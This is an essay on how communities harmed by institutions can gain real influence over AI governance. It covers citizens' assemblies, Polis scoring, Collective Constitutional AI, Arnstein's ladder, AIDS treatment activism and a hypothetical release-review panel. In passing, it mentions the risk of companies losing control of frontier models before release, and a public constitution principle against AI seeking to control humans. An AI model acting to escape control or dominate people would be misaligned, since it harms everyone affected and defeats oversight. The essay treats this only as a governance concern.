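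Quotas cannot correct for something the organisers have not recorded. Suppose 60 percent of a community distrusts the organisers, and 2 percent of those people volunteer, compared with 6 percent of the rest. Only a third of the volunteers would then be distrustful. If the organisers set aside ten seats for the community, three or four would go to distrustful people instead of six, and the assembly would still meet its quotas. Organisers could ask about trust in the questionnaire and set a quota for it, but they would need enough replies from distrustful people to fill it.

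More people drop out when they learn how much time an assembly takes. Many organisers pay members and cover travel and childcare, because people with low incomes or irregular shifts could not come otherwise. But welfare recipients may have to declare the payment. An Australian who once received a false Robodebt bill might not want to explain an irregular payment to the benefits agency. Most of the Swiss members had jobs and enough money, and many voted regularly, so they were probably not the people most estranged from public institutions.

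Assembly members spent much of the first two days hearing evidence and questioning the speakers. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works, and two members of parliament discussed regulation and data security. In one of its final proposals, the assembly asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. The members may simply have thought this was a good use of money, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But someone who already distrusted the university would notice that it had organised the assembly, supplied the main speaker and stood to gain from the result.

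What people hear may also affect how much they fear a catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk on existential risk from AI, which included a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the risk, if nobody impeded AI's development, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The Swiss members, by contrast, ended their four days with a more favourable view of AI on average. The speakers may not explain the difference, because people who go to a talk about existential risk are not a random sample. Still, a community that doubts the organisers has good reason to ask to choose some of the speakers.

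Assemblies do much of their work in small groups. *From Clicks to Consensus*, a 2026 paper on consent assemblies, explains that organisers seat participants so that each group has a mix of attitudes and backgrounds. This exposes people to unfamiliar views, but it can isolate members of a small community. If three of them sit at different tables, each has to explain the community's history alone, but if they sit together, people at the other tables don't hear from them.

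The Swiss groups identified eight clusters of issues, which the assembly reduced to five by choosing some and merging others. On the last day, members discussed proposals, voted when they had to choose between them, and watched on a large screen as the organisers edited the wording. Merging makes a long list manageable, but it can obscure a specific demand. For example, a call to stop police using facial recognition might be reduced to half a sentence under "responsible use".

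Assembly organisers often pass on only the recommendations that more than 75 percent of members support in the final vote, according to *From Clicks to Consensus*. In an assembly of 100, a proposal backed by all ten members from one community would still need support from at least 66 of the other 90.

### Making room for a small community

A simple lottery can easily leave a small group with no seats. If a group makes up a share *p* of a large population, the chance that it gets none of *n* seats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group that is 1 percent of the population and an assembly of 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The group has a 37 percent chance of getting exactly one seat and a 26 percent chance of getting two or more. In an assembly of 40, like the Swiss one, the chance of getting no seat rises to 67 percent.

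Distrust makes these odds worse. If members of the group are half as likely as other people to volunteer, their chance of having no seat in the assembly of 100 rises from 37 to about 60 percent. Even if they volunteer at the same rate as everyone else, the assembly would need nearly 300 seats to give them a 95 percent chance of at least one.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three AI constitutions, the documents that set out how a company's models should behave. A company would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. Frazier wants the council to be representative, but unless its organisers took special steps, there would be about a 37 percent chance that it included no one who identifies only as American Indian or Alaska Native. Members of the public could propose a constitution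 by gathering 100,000 signatures, but a people as small as the Havasupai would need a great deal of help from outsiders to do so.

A standing assembly would improve a small group's odds of getting a seat over time. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report recommending a permanent one for Britain. If such an assembly drew 100 new members each year, a group making up 1 percent of the population would have more than a 99 percent chance of getting at least one seat within five years. But that seat might come too late to influence decisions made in the early years.

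Organisers can guarantee a group a place in the assembly by reserving a seat for it. This is easy to do, but it leaves one person to speak for everyone in the group, including people who disagree with her, and in an assembly of 100 the other 99 members can outvote her. An assembly of that size could not reserve a seat for every recognised tribe in the United States. An Indigenous nation that takes part as a nation would also need to choose its own representative rather than have one picked by lottery.

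Another option is oversampling, which gives a group more seats than its share of the population would justify. If a group making up 1 percent of the population had ten of 100 seats, its members could disagree openly and join several discussion tables. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* describes a mild version of this. The organisers needed 105 people to discuss climate and food. They drew random points on a world map, taking account of population, and allowed slightly more places for the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Local organisations then looked for participants near those points, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). Distrustful people may be more willing to accept an invitation from a local group they know.

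Organisers would find it harder to decide whom to oversample for an assembly on AI than for one on climate change. Scientists can estimate which countries climate change will hurt most, but different AI risks may affect different people. Those most exposed to wrongful arrest, for example, are not necessarily those most exposed to an engineered pandemic.

Oversampling a group also gives it more influence over the vote. Organisers could correct for this by counting each of the group's ten votes as 0.1 and each of the other 90 as 1.1, which would restore the group's 1 percent share. But members of an abused community are unlikely to trust a process that counts each of their votes as a tenth of a vote. It might be better to count every vote equally and publish the group's votes next to the total, so that everyone can see whether the majority overruled the group.

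The group could also hold its own meeting before the joint one. Its members could discuss what happened to them without first having to convince strangers that it happened. They could choose their own experts, find out where they disagree, and settle on a few proposals. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists five options for public participation in AI governance, including a similar one that would combine a global assembly chosen by lottery with community assemblies that people organise for themselves.

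A separate meeting takes extra time and money, and the most confident or best-connected people may dominate a meeting that a community organises for itself. People who already agree can also become more extreme when they talk only to each other, though this matters less if they then have to defend their proposals to everyone else. For a community that expects others to ignore it, the most helpful arrangement is probably a separate meeting followed by extra seats in the joint one. Organisers could not do this for every group with a claim to it, so they would have to explain how they chose between groups.

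### How Polis scores agreement

An assembly can include a few hundred people at most. To hear from more, organisers can use Polis, a free online tool where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Unlike an ordinary poll, it ranks statements by their support in every opinion group, not only by their total support.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) give the formula in *Polis*. The software calculates each group's smoothed rate of agreement with a statement, (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes), and then multiplies the groups' rates together. The added 1 and 2 stop a few early votes from producing an extreme result. If nobody in a group has voted on a statement, the group's rate is one half, and if one person has voted and agreed, it is two thirds instead of 100 percent.

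Suppose everyone in a group of 900 people and a group of 100 votes on two statements. Statement A has the support of 90 percent of the large group and 20 percent of the small one, while statement B has the support of 75 percent of each.

| | Agree in group of 900 | Agree in group of 100 | Plain count | Polis score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement A | 810 | 20 | 83% | 811/902 × 21/102 = 0.19 |
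| Statement B | 675 | 75 | 75% | 676/902 × 76/102 = 0.56 |

A plain count would rank statement A first, but Polis ranks B well above it because most of the small group rejects A. This seems to protect an abused community well, but only if Polis identifies that community as a group.

Polis groups participants using only their votes, without data on whether they are Black, Indigenous or poor. It places people with similar votes close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into two to five clusters. In a 2015 discussion of Uber in Taiwan, it sorted 1,238 participants into a cluster that supported the company and one that opposed it. Both clusters wanted drivers to have liability insurance, an agreement that a poll asking only whether people supported or opposed Uber would have missed.

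Members of an abused community may disagree about most things and end up in different clusters. Suppose the 100 people in the example are members of such a community, and Polis puts 60 of them in a cluster of 600 and 40 in a cluster of 400. The votes are unchanged, and in each cluster 20 percent of the community members and 90 percent of everyone else still support statement A. Statement A now has 83 percent support in both clusters and scores 0.69, so it beats B, which still scores 0.56, even though four fifths of the community oppose A.

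The formula is also better at blocking statements a group dislikes than at promoting the ones it needs. If 95 percent of the group of 100 wanted protection from police surveillance but only 40 percent of the other 900 agreed, the statement would score 0.38. Polis also does not record how much a statement matters to its supporters, although Small and colleagues suggest adding this. It discards anyone who votes on fewer than seven statements, so a wary visitor who leaves early has no effect on the clusters.

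Organisers could ask participants which communities they belong to and publish separate results for each community. Participants would have to trust the organisers with that information, and small communities would need enough participants for their results to be reliable.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask Americans how an AI chatbot should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults took part, in a sample meant to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that the training method could not meet, which left 275 statements.

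Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the statements by the formula and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic already used. The lowest qualifying score was about 0.72, which a statement would reach if 85 percent of each group agreed with it. The researchers then combined similar ideas to produce a constitution of 75 principles. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's version, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

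Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with no meaningful loss of ability in language or mathematics. They had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. The public's model was only a research model, but Anthropic later added a principle on disability from this work to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

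The sample had no quota for race, because the survey company did not track it. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, since an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that participants "spoke for" anyone. These are reasonable concerns, but without that analysis nobody can tell whether the principles suited Black participants as well as white ones.

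The researchers started the discussion with several statements, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". The 75 principles include general statements against racism and discrimination but not this one, perhaps because people in both opinion groups could agree more easily with the general statements than with a call to put some communities first.

The public's constitution addresses catastrophe by instructing the model to prefer answers that are less likely to "threaten humanity" and least likely to "control, rule, or lead humans". These principles shape what a chatbot writes, but participants were not asked whether companies should build more powerful models or what risk of losing control of them would be acceptable.

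### Public deliberations in 2025 and 2026

The Swiss assembly came closer to those questions. In the survey before it, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's five themes were the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of human creations, and responsible use. Loss of control was not among them, but members asked in their preamble for limits on AI systems' power to decide for themselves. The 20 proposals include a federal AI office, an independent audit body, and a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. The EPFL AI Center describes the proposals as a basis for further academic and political debate.

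Switzerland has its own history of institutional abuse. Between 1926 and 1973 the charity Pro Juventute, with official support, took about 600 children from the Yenish, a traditionally travelling people. The assembly had only 40 seats and no quota for the Yenish or for others the Swiss authorities had removed from their families, so it could easily have included none of them.

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that in October 2025 researchers asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about AI policy, and compared their opinions with those of control groups. Participants considered proposals from Colorado's law on algorithms that make important decisions about people. This subject matters a great deal to communities that automated systems have harmed, but it is separate from catastrophic risk. Colorado's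 two federally recognised tribes have a few thousand members in a state of nearly six million people, so a random sample of 52 would almost certainly include none of them.

A month later, Meta and other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, held a forum with Stanford on AI agents, which can carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports a sample of 503 people in India and the United States. Participants were asked how people should use agents and where users see most value in them. Both questions concern the use of a product, so a participant who thought companies should not release agents at all would have had to raise this herself. Stanford FSI (2026) presents the forum as a way for companies to make products that respond to public opinion, and more companies planned to join another forum in 2026. The sample left out people in every other country,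 including those whom agents might affect even if they never use one.

In the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, 1,103 people in 69 countries gave opinions and voted on those of others. Of these participants, 36.6 percent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Some of them may think highly of AI, and others may think poorly of their politicians. The organisers say the sample does not represent any country's population. It averaged about 16 people per country, so they could learn very little from it about a minority within one country.

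A European Union panel on democracy considered AI as one of several subjects. About 150 randomly selected EU citizens from all 27 member states met three times and made 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. They asked for reliable information and safer online spaces, among other things, and the European Commission said the recommendations would inform its work. A panel of citizens excludes migrants and asylum seekers without EU citizenship, who may have the most to fear from automated border checks.

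A larger exercise could miss the same people. Democracy Without Borders describes plans for discussions in 2025 and 2026 with 10,000 people from more than 100 countries, chosen to match each country's population by age, gender and education. A country's sample could meet all three targets and still include nobody from a minority that its government had abused.

The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises a proposal to connect local discussions with global meetings on AI. A community could then reach its own view before an international body considered the issue. The community would still need someone to present that view at the global meeting, and a way to check that the final text had not weakened it.

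## What gives participants real influence

Organisers can choose a representative group, inform it well and still ignore everything it recommends. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks the ways officials involve the public by how much power each gives them. Arnstein had been chief adviser on participation to Model Cities, a US programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. The table applies her eight rungs, starting from the bottom, to an invented police force that wants to buy facial recognition software.

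| Rung | Arnstein's level | What the police do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Put residents on a committee and use their names to promote the purchase |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Offer classes to cure residents of their fear of the software |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Announce the purchase |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Ask for opinions, then decide alone |
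| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Give two residents seats on a board that officials control |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate rules with a residents' organisation that neither side can change alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Accept a board on which residents have most of the votes, or a residents' veto |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Leave the programme and its budget to residents |

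Consultation sometimes works. Model Cities planners in Denver assumed that residents needed shopping lessons, because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. Although nothing obliged the planners to listen, they dropped the lessons and agreed to create new credit institutions.

Residents of Philadelphia won formal power in the city's Model Cities programme. Officials wrote a funding application of more than 400 pages, then asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened to protest unless they got a couple of weeks to review it. They came back with a new section on participation, which the city adopted word for word. It gave their organisation five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, partly to hire its own planners. The committee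 also could not send a plan to the city council until it had settled any differences with the residents.

Philadelphia's residents could therefore block a plan, but they could not make the council adopt one of theirs. A veto gives people less power than control does, but far more than a hearing. Only about 15 of the first 75 cities in the Model Cities program shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, residents' anger forced the city to negotiate.

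Arnstein's ladder measures how much power participants have, not the quality of the decisions. Arnstein acknowledges that community control, the top rung, may cost more, break up public services and let opportunists exploit their own neighbours. It is also the wrong goal where an AI model could endanger everyone, since no single community can accept that risk on behalf of the rest.

### How influence disappears after people have spoken

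Officials can limit what people ask for by not telling them what is possible. In surveys paid for by US anti-poverty programmes, poor mothers repeatedly put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists. Most did not know what else was available, and Arnstein suspects they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was an option.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) tries to explain why public bodies keep consulting people about AI without changing their plans. It analyses 22 documents about AI and surveillance technology from three places in the United States, including contracts, evaluations, laws and one text by a community group in each place. Pandey and Saxena noted whose views appeared, how officials described the public's contribution and their own decisions, and which objections recorded elsewhere were missing from the official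 account.

They call their explanation the "legibility trap". An agency has to prove that it consulted people, so it records things it can count or sort, such as attendance and comments by theme. It usually chooses these categories before anyone speaks. A request for larger print on a form fits them easily, but a demand that the agency not use the system at all may not fit any of them.

Since 2016, officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used software to score families reported for suspected child abuse or neglect. The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and listed six meetings, but the stakeholders it named were its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Pandey and Saxena found no sign that the scored families had taken part. Such families had objected to other researchers that the software treats poverty as a danger to children,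 but the official documents do not mention this objection. The county's ethical review found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate tool available, which excluded the question of whether the county should score families at all.

Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. The council heard objections on 29 September 2020, eight months after police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, and then voted to extend the contract. Tawana Petty, a community organiser, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools".

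Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned Petty's charge of racial injustice into one more preference to weigh against others. Tate may instead have understood her argument and disagreed, since many crime victims in Detroit are Black too. The documents cannot settle this because they show only what officials wrote. But nobody had to answer Petty, so residents could not tell whether the council had rejected her argument or missed it.

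When nobody answers, the same people have to come back and repeat themselves. After years of campaigning, Petty said she was "beyond exhausted". Some Model Cities residents went to three to five meetings a week, and people in some neighbourhoods were so tired of surveys that they demanded a fee for interviews. "Nothing ever happens with those damned questions," one woman complained. Pandey and Saxena consider it a harm in itself when people repeatedly get no answer, because it wears down their capacity to act politically. They rely mainly on theory and on Petty's experience, so it is unclear how common this harm is. If worn-out residents stop attending meetings, officials may wrongly conclude that they are satisfied.

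Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, use the term "participation-washing" for involvement that makes a project look democratic while exploiting the people involved or leaving them without power. They warn that when a city requires workshops before it grants a permit, experts may hold the workshops and ignore what they hear. They also count unpaid work as participation. People who pick out traffic lights to prove they are human may be helping to train image software, usually without having agreed to it.

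A company can sincerely want people's views and still give them no power. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports that large American companies involved office workers in designing new technology in the 1970s and 1980s because it improved the products and saved time and money. The workers did not need to benefit. Sloane and colleagues add that companies want to sell the same product everywhere, but consultation covers only the people and places involved. Residents of Detroit might help a company correct a chatbot's mistakes, and the company could release it in Lagos the next week without asking anyone there.

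Pandey and Saxena treat Oakland, California, as a partial counter-case. Residents who had organised against a surveillance centre at the port won a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. City agencies now need the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The council must first consider the commission's recommendation and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. Agencies must also report on their use of the technology every year. The commission has more influence than its advisory role suggests, because its review has to come before the purchase and the agency has to justify what it wants to buy. Judged by that role alone, it would rank no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder.

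Even so, the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to provide documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena conclude that participants need a legal power to refuse that exists before they are consulted, a reviewing body outside the agency, a burden of proof that falls on the agency, and regular reports afterwards. These conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is limited. The documents on Oakland's law show how it works on paper, but not whether the police bought less equipment or made fewer wrongful arrests because of it.

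Pandey and Saxena say their argument would fail if a well-designed process had made officials accountable for a public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such case. Outside AI, American AIDS activists came close to providing a counterexample.

### How AIDS activists changed drug trials

Gay men had reasons to distrust medicine before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. American psychiatrists, for example, had classed homosexuality as a mental illness until 1973. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) describes how the epidemic increased both distrust of medical experts and dependence on them.

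*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) follows AIDS activists who worked on treatments. In the mid-1980s they demanded that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve drugs faster, and some set up "buyers clubs" to import unproven ones. They later realised that faster approval would achieve little if there were hardly any drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for trials. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and again at the NIH's in 1990. The protests got officials' attention, but the activists also needed to discuss the details of research.

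AIDS activists taught themselves the science. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand. His list grew into a 50-page glossary for members of ACT UP, the best-known AIDS activist group. Brenda Lein took home a stack of papers about a foot high and did not understand a word, but after about ten readings she decided that medical jargon was no harder than surfers' slang. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to researchers contained mistakes he would have punished in a medical student, but he later considered Harrington an important contributor.

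The main dispute was about who could join a trial. Researchers wanted "clean" data from similar patients, so they often excluded people who had taken other drugs. Terry Sutton hoped an experimental drug would stop a viral infection from blinding him, but researchers excluded him from the trial because he had already tried another treatment. The rules also led other patients to lie to get into trials or secretly take additional medicines, which made the data less reliable.

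Activists took up an existing alternative. Alvan Feinstein, a clinical trials specialist at Yale, had already distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients, from "pragmatic" ones, which include the mix of people doctors actually treat. The activists argued that pragmatic trials were fairer, because more people could get experimental drugs, and more useful. A doctor treating a woman who takes three other medicines would learn little from a trial that included only men who took none. Some biostatisticians agreed with the activists.

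Activists eventually became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and gained representation at FDA meetings on new drugs. Trials began to accept a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. The activists also helped widen the definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women with HIV.

The activists gained influence partly through their knowledge, but also because researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the instructions, and the activists had persuaded researchers that they spoke for those patients. AI companies depend much less on any one community. The activists could also learn from published papers and scientific conferences, whereas the company that built an unreleased AI model usually holds the most important evidence about it. The activists mostly wanted permission to take risks with their own bodies,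 while communities worried about AI may want to stop a company from imposing risks on them.

The campaign lost activists to burnout, illness and death, including Sutton, who died around 1989. Groups in several cities split, partly over whether members who negotiated with officials had become too close to them. A gap also opened between self-taught experts and other activists. Some leaders came to favour the stricter trials they had once opposed, and critics took this as a sign that the leaders had become too taken with science. Epstein finds little evidence that officials had co-opted them, and people who had lost hope of a quick cure had good reason to want more reliable results.

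Many affected people also had little say. The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. The NIH required its community group to represent everyone affected by HIV, including women and people who injected drugs, but gay men still dominated it. One activist said afterwards, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Epstein notes that African Americans, whom researchers had abused in past experiments, might be far less eager to join new ones. A campaign for access to experimental drugs could have looked to some of them like a campaign for more experiments.

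### What participants need

Participants have the most influence when they join before officials have decided which options to consider. AIDS activists achieved more once they turned from the approval of finished drugs to the design of trials. Detroit residents got their hearing three years after the police had signed the contract. People who join late can still have influence if they have the power to stop what officials have begun. The Philadelphia residents also joined late, but they could still endanger the city's grant.

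Participants also need time, which costs money. Four two-hour meetings a week take up the equivalent of a fifth of a full-time job. Philadelphia paid residents' leaders $7 a meeting, roughly $60 in today's money. The AIDS movement could draw on a community with many professionals and an unusual ability to raise funds. Poorer communities would depend more on pay.

Participants need their own advisers as well as pay, because pay does not help them understand a technical proposal. Many Model Cities residents did not know that they could refuse help from city technicians they distrusted. Philadelphia's organisation could hire its own staff. The AIDS activists taught themselves much of what they knew, with help from sympathetic scientists and doctors. In AI, an adviser who hopes for a job or research grant from the company under review would not be independent enough.

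Advisers can do little without evidence. The dispute in Oakland suggests that a commission may not get the documents it needs even when it has a legal role in the decision. A law could discourage an agency from withholding documents by blocking the purchase until it hands them over.

Officials should have to answer each recommendation in writing and explain any rejection. Under that rule, Detroit's council would have had to respond to Petty's argument about race. Pandey and Saxena also want agencies to publish dissenting testimony and demands not to use a system. A written answer is a weak protection by itself, because officials can politely reject every recommendation. It becomes more useful if participants can also delay the decision, because officials who want to move quickly then have a reason to negotiate.

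Any power to delay or refuse needs protection from loopholes. In 2021 Detroit's council began requiring a public hearing and a vote before the city deployed new surveillance technology. But it made an exception for "exigent circumstances" and left the police to define them. A safer law would have someone other than the police decide whether there was an emergency, and would end the exception after a fixed period.

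Finally, people need redress if the decision harms them. Arnstein describes a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home with advice to give the child sugar water. He complained to a local anti-poverty board, which invited him to child care classes instead of investigating. In Oakland, by contrast, critics could go to court when they thought the city had broken its surveillance law. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, but a judge can order an agency to act.

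### A veto over military AI

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving institutions a formal power to veto the military use of AI research. A university committee could, for example, refuse to license software to a buyer who planned to use it in weapons without meaningful human control, or for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. Funders could require universities to set up such committees. The veto is meant to apply to the transfer and use of technology, not to research or publication. However, the paper's sample grant conditions would require a committee to review some research before publication, which could also restrict science.

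One precedent is the review boards that the United States required for research on human subjects after the Tuskegee study. These boards can stop a study before it begins, but they protect the people who take part, not outsiders whom the results might harm. With military AI, most of the danger is to outsiders. Another precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but cannot halt a weapons programme. It can only refer the matter to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

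Sahoo and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model. In a chain of *n* people or organisations, each of which coordinates with the others with probability α, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

ρ = αⁿ⁻¹/*n*.

With six of them and α = 0.95, ρ is about 13 percent. With a veto, ρ is 100 percent because the veto is assumed to work perfectly. The model illustrates how responsibility gets lost when many organisations share it, but it is not evidence that a veto works.

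The sample committee has three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, a lawyer and two community representatives, and any five of the eight can impose a veto. The community representatives therefore need three more votes to impose a veto, while the other six members could impose one without them. This does not fit the paper's claim that affected communities should hold veto power directly.

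An obvious objection to the proposal is that reviews would slow work down too much. Sahoo and colleagues reply that a review would take 30 to 60 days, which is short compared with research that lasts for years. But that is a long time for an army at war, or for a company that releases a new model every few months. Sahoo and colleagues also argue that a universal rule would at least delay all competitors equally, but a university's veto would not bind a foreign army or a private weapons manufacturer.

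Secrecy is a harder problem. The committee is supposed to publish its decisions while protecting sensitive information, but its members might have to judge a classified weapon. If they needed security clearance, the government could exclude its critics by denying them clearance. A community that the same government had abused would have good reason to doubt a committee chosen this way.

Critics may also say that ordinary people lack the expertise to judge military technology. The AIDS activists show that some can acquire a great deal of technical expertise, though it took them years. Members of a surveilled community may also know things that engineers do not, such as how police behave when software gives them someone's name, and they can contribute this knowledge without understanding how the software works.

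A veto can also create holdouts, people who block a good decision to get something unrelated in return. The five-vote rule makes this difficult because no member can block a decision alone, but it also leaves the two community representatives without a veto of their own. One compromise would be to let the two of them delay a decision but require a larger majority to refuse it permanently. Sahoo and colleagues would also limit vetoes to listed dangers and allow appeals, which would make it harder for a government to use vetoes to suppress research it disliked.

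### Reviewing the release of a dangerous model

Suppose a company has built a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) that could help both vaccine researchers and someone trying to make a biological weapon. The law requires technical evaluators and a panel of 12 people from affected communities to approve its release. Organisers chose some panel members by lottery, and Indigenous governments and community organisations named others. The panel has a paid staff and its own biologist, and it starts work when the company plans its safety tests, months before the intended release.

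The members do not have to judge the biology. The table divides the work between them and others.

| Question | Who decides | What the panel sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much would the model help someone make a weapon? | Technical evaluators | In confidence: test results and disagreements among evaluators, but no dangerous instructions |
| How often do the safeguards fail? | Technical evaluators | In confidence: failure rates and past incidents, but no methods for defeating the safeguards |
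| Do the benefits justify the remaining risk, and who should have access? | The panel, if the evaluators have not refused | Summaries of the evidence and forecasts of the benefits |
| When may the company report a user to the police? | The panel, within the law | Proposed rules and rates of false alarms for different languages |
| Has the company broken a condition? | A court or regulator, if the panel complains | In confidence: incident reports |

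In this invented case, the evaluators estimate that releasing the model to everyone would create a yearly chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of an outbreak that kills a million people, which is 100 to 1,000 deaths a year on average. Limiting access to approved laboratories would cut the risk by 90%, to between 10 and 100 expected deaths a year. The evaluators also expect medical research with the model to save 300 lives a year if everyone has access and 200 if only the laboratories do.

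At the low estimate of the danger, general release saves a net 200 lives a year, compared with 190 for limited release. At the high estimate, general release causes 700 more deaths than it prevents, while limited release still prevents 100 more than it causes. The evaluators cannot say which estimate is right, so the panel has to decide how cautious to be. It also has to consider that poor communities would probably suffer most in an outbreak, while the first new treatments might go to patients who already have good care. The panel could reasonably choose limited release and require the company to give laboratories in poorer countries access too.

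Any three members can delay the release for up to 30 days, until the company answers their objection in writing. A small community could use this power if, for example, the monitoring software kept flagging harmless questions in its language. At least eight members must agree to refuse the release, and they must give reasons connected to the model's risks or to who would bear them. The company can appeal to a court. These rules limit holdouts and delay, but eight members could still overrule the community with the most to lose.

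The panel can be more cautious than the evaluators, but it cannot approve a model they have rejected, because a pandemic would also endanger people who have no representative on the panel. If the company plans to publish the model's files for anyone to download, the panel must decide first, because no court can get every copy back afterward. If the company keeps the model on its own computers, a regulator can still cut off access later.

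Confidentiality could damage the panel's standing with the people it represents. A member who comes home and says "I agreed, but I can't tell you why" may sound as if the company has won her over. The panel could publish its votes, its general reasons and any dissent. Its biologist could read the full test results and check whether the summaries were fair. Communities would still have to trust the biologist and the members, but fixed terms would let them replace members who had grown too close to the company.

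Reviewing a release also comes too late for some dangers. The company's own staff may use the model for months beforehand, when someone could steal it or the company could lose control of it. A government would need separate rules for that period, and the panel's approval of a release should not count as approval of the risks the company had already taken.

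## What wins or loses trust after harm

Eunice Rivers, a Black nurse, worked on the Tuskegee syphilis study for almost all of its forty years. She drove the men to their examinations, visited them at home and helped their families with burial money. Many of the men trusted her, and the doctors relied on her to keep them in the study. By most accounts she cared about the men, but her kindness did not show that the doctors were treating them.

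The study's organisers made people trust an institution, which is a different aim from making the institution deserve that trust. A company can seek trust by using a well-liked spokesperson, but to deserve it, the company has to correct its faults, let outsiders check its work and accept a penalty when it fails. A survey of public trust might show the same improvement either way.

Winning trust without deserving it is manipulation, because it leads people to take a risk they would refuse if they knew the facts. One way to judge a method of winning trust is to ask whether it would work equally well for an institution with something to hide. A friendly nurse would help such an institution just as much, but test results that outsiders can check would not, at least not for long. An institution that sincerely believes it deserves trust but has never checked is careless rather than dishonest, though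 the people who rely on it run the same risk.

People can also reject trustworthy advice, as Pakistani parents did when they refused a vaccine that worked. An institution that has corrected its conduct therefore still has reason to consider who should deliver its message.

### Black and non-Black doctors

For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Alsan, Garrick and Graziani recruited more than 1,300 Black men from about 20 barbershops and two flea markets in Oakland, California, and offered them a free health check. About half came, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of 14 male doctors, some Black and the rest white or Asian American. Each man first saw his doctor's photograph on a tablet and chose from five services: measurements of weight and blood pressure, blood tests for diabetes and cholesterol, and a flu vaccine. He then met the doctor and could change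 his choices.

The photograph did not change how many services the men chose. After the meeting, men with a Black doctor were 18 percentage points more likely to accept a service. The gap was 20 points for the diabetes test and 26 for the cholesterol test. Doctors of every background persuaded some men to accept the simple measurements, but only the Black doctors increased demand for the services that involved a needle.

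The men rated Black and non-Black doctors equally highly on feedback forms, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the effect. Alsan and colleagues attribute it mainly to better communication, since the men talked more about their health with Black doctors. In a separate survey, nearly 65 percent of Black men chose a Black doctor as the one who would understand their concerns, but only about half chose one as the best qualified.

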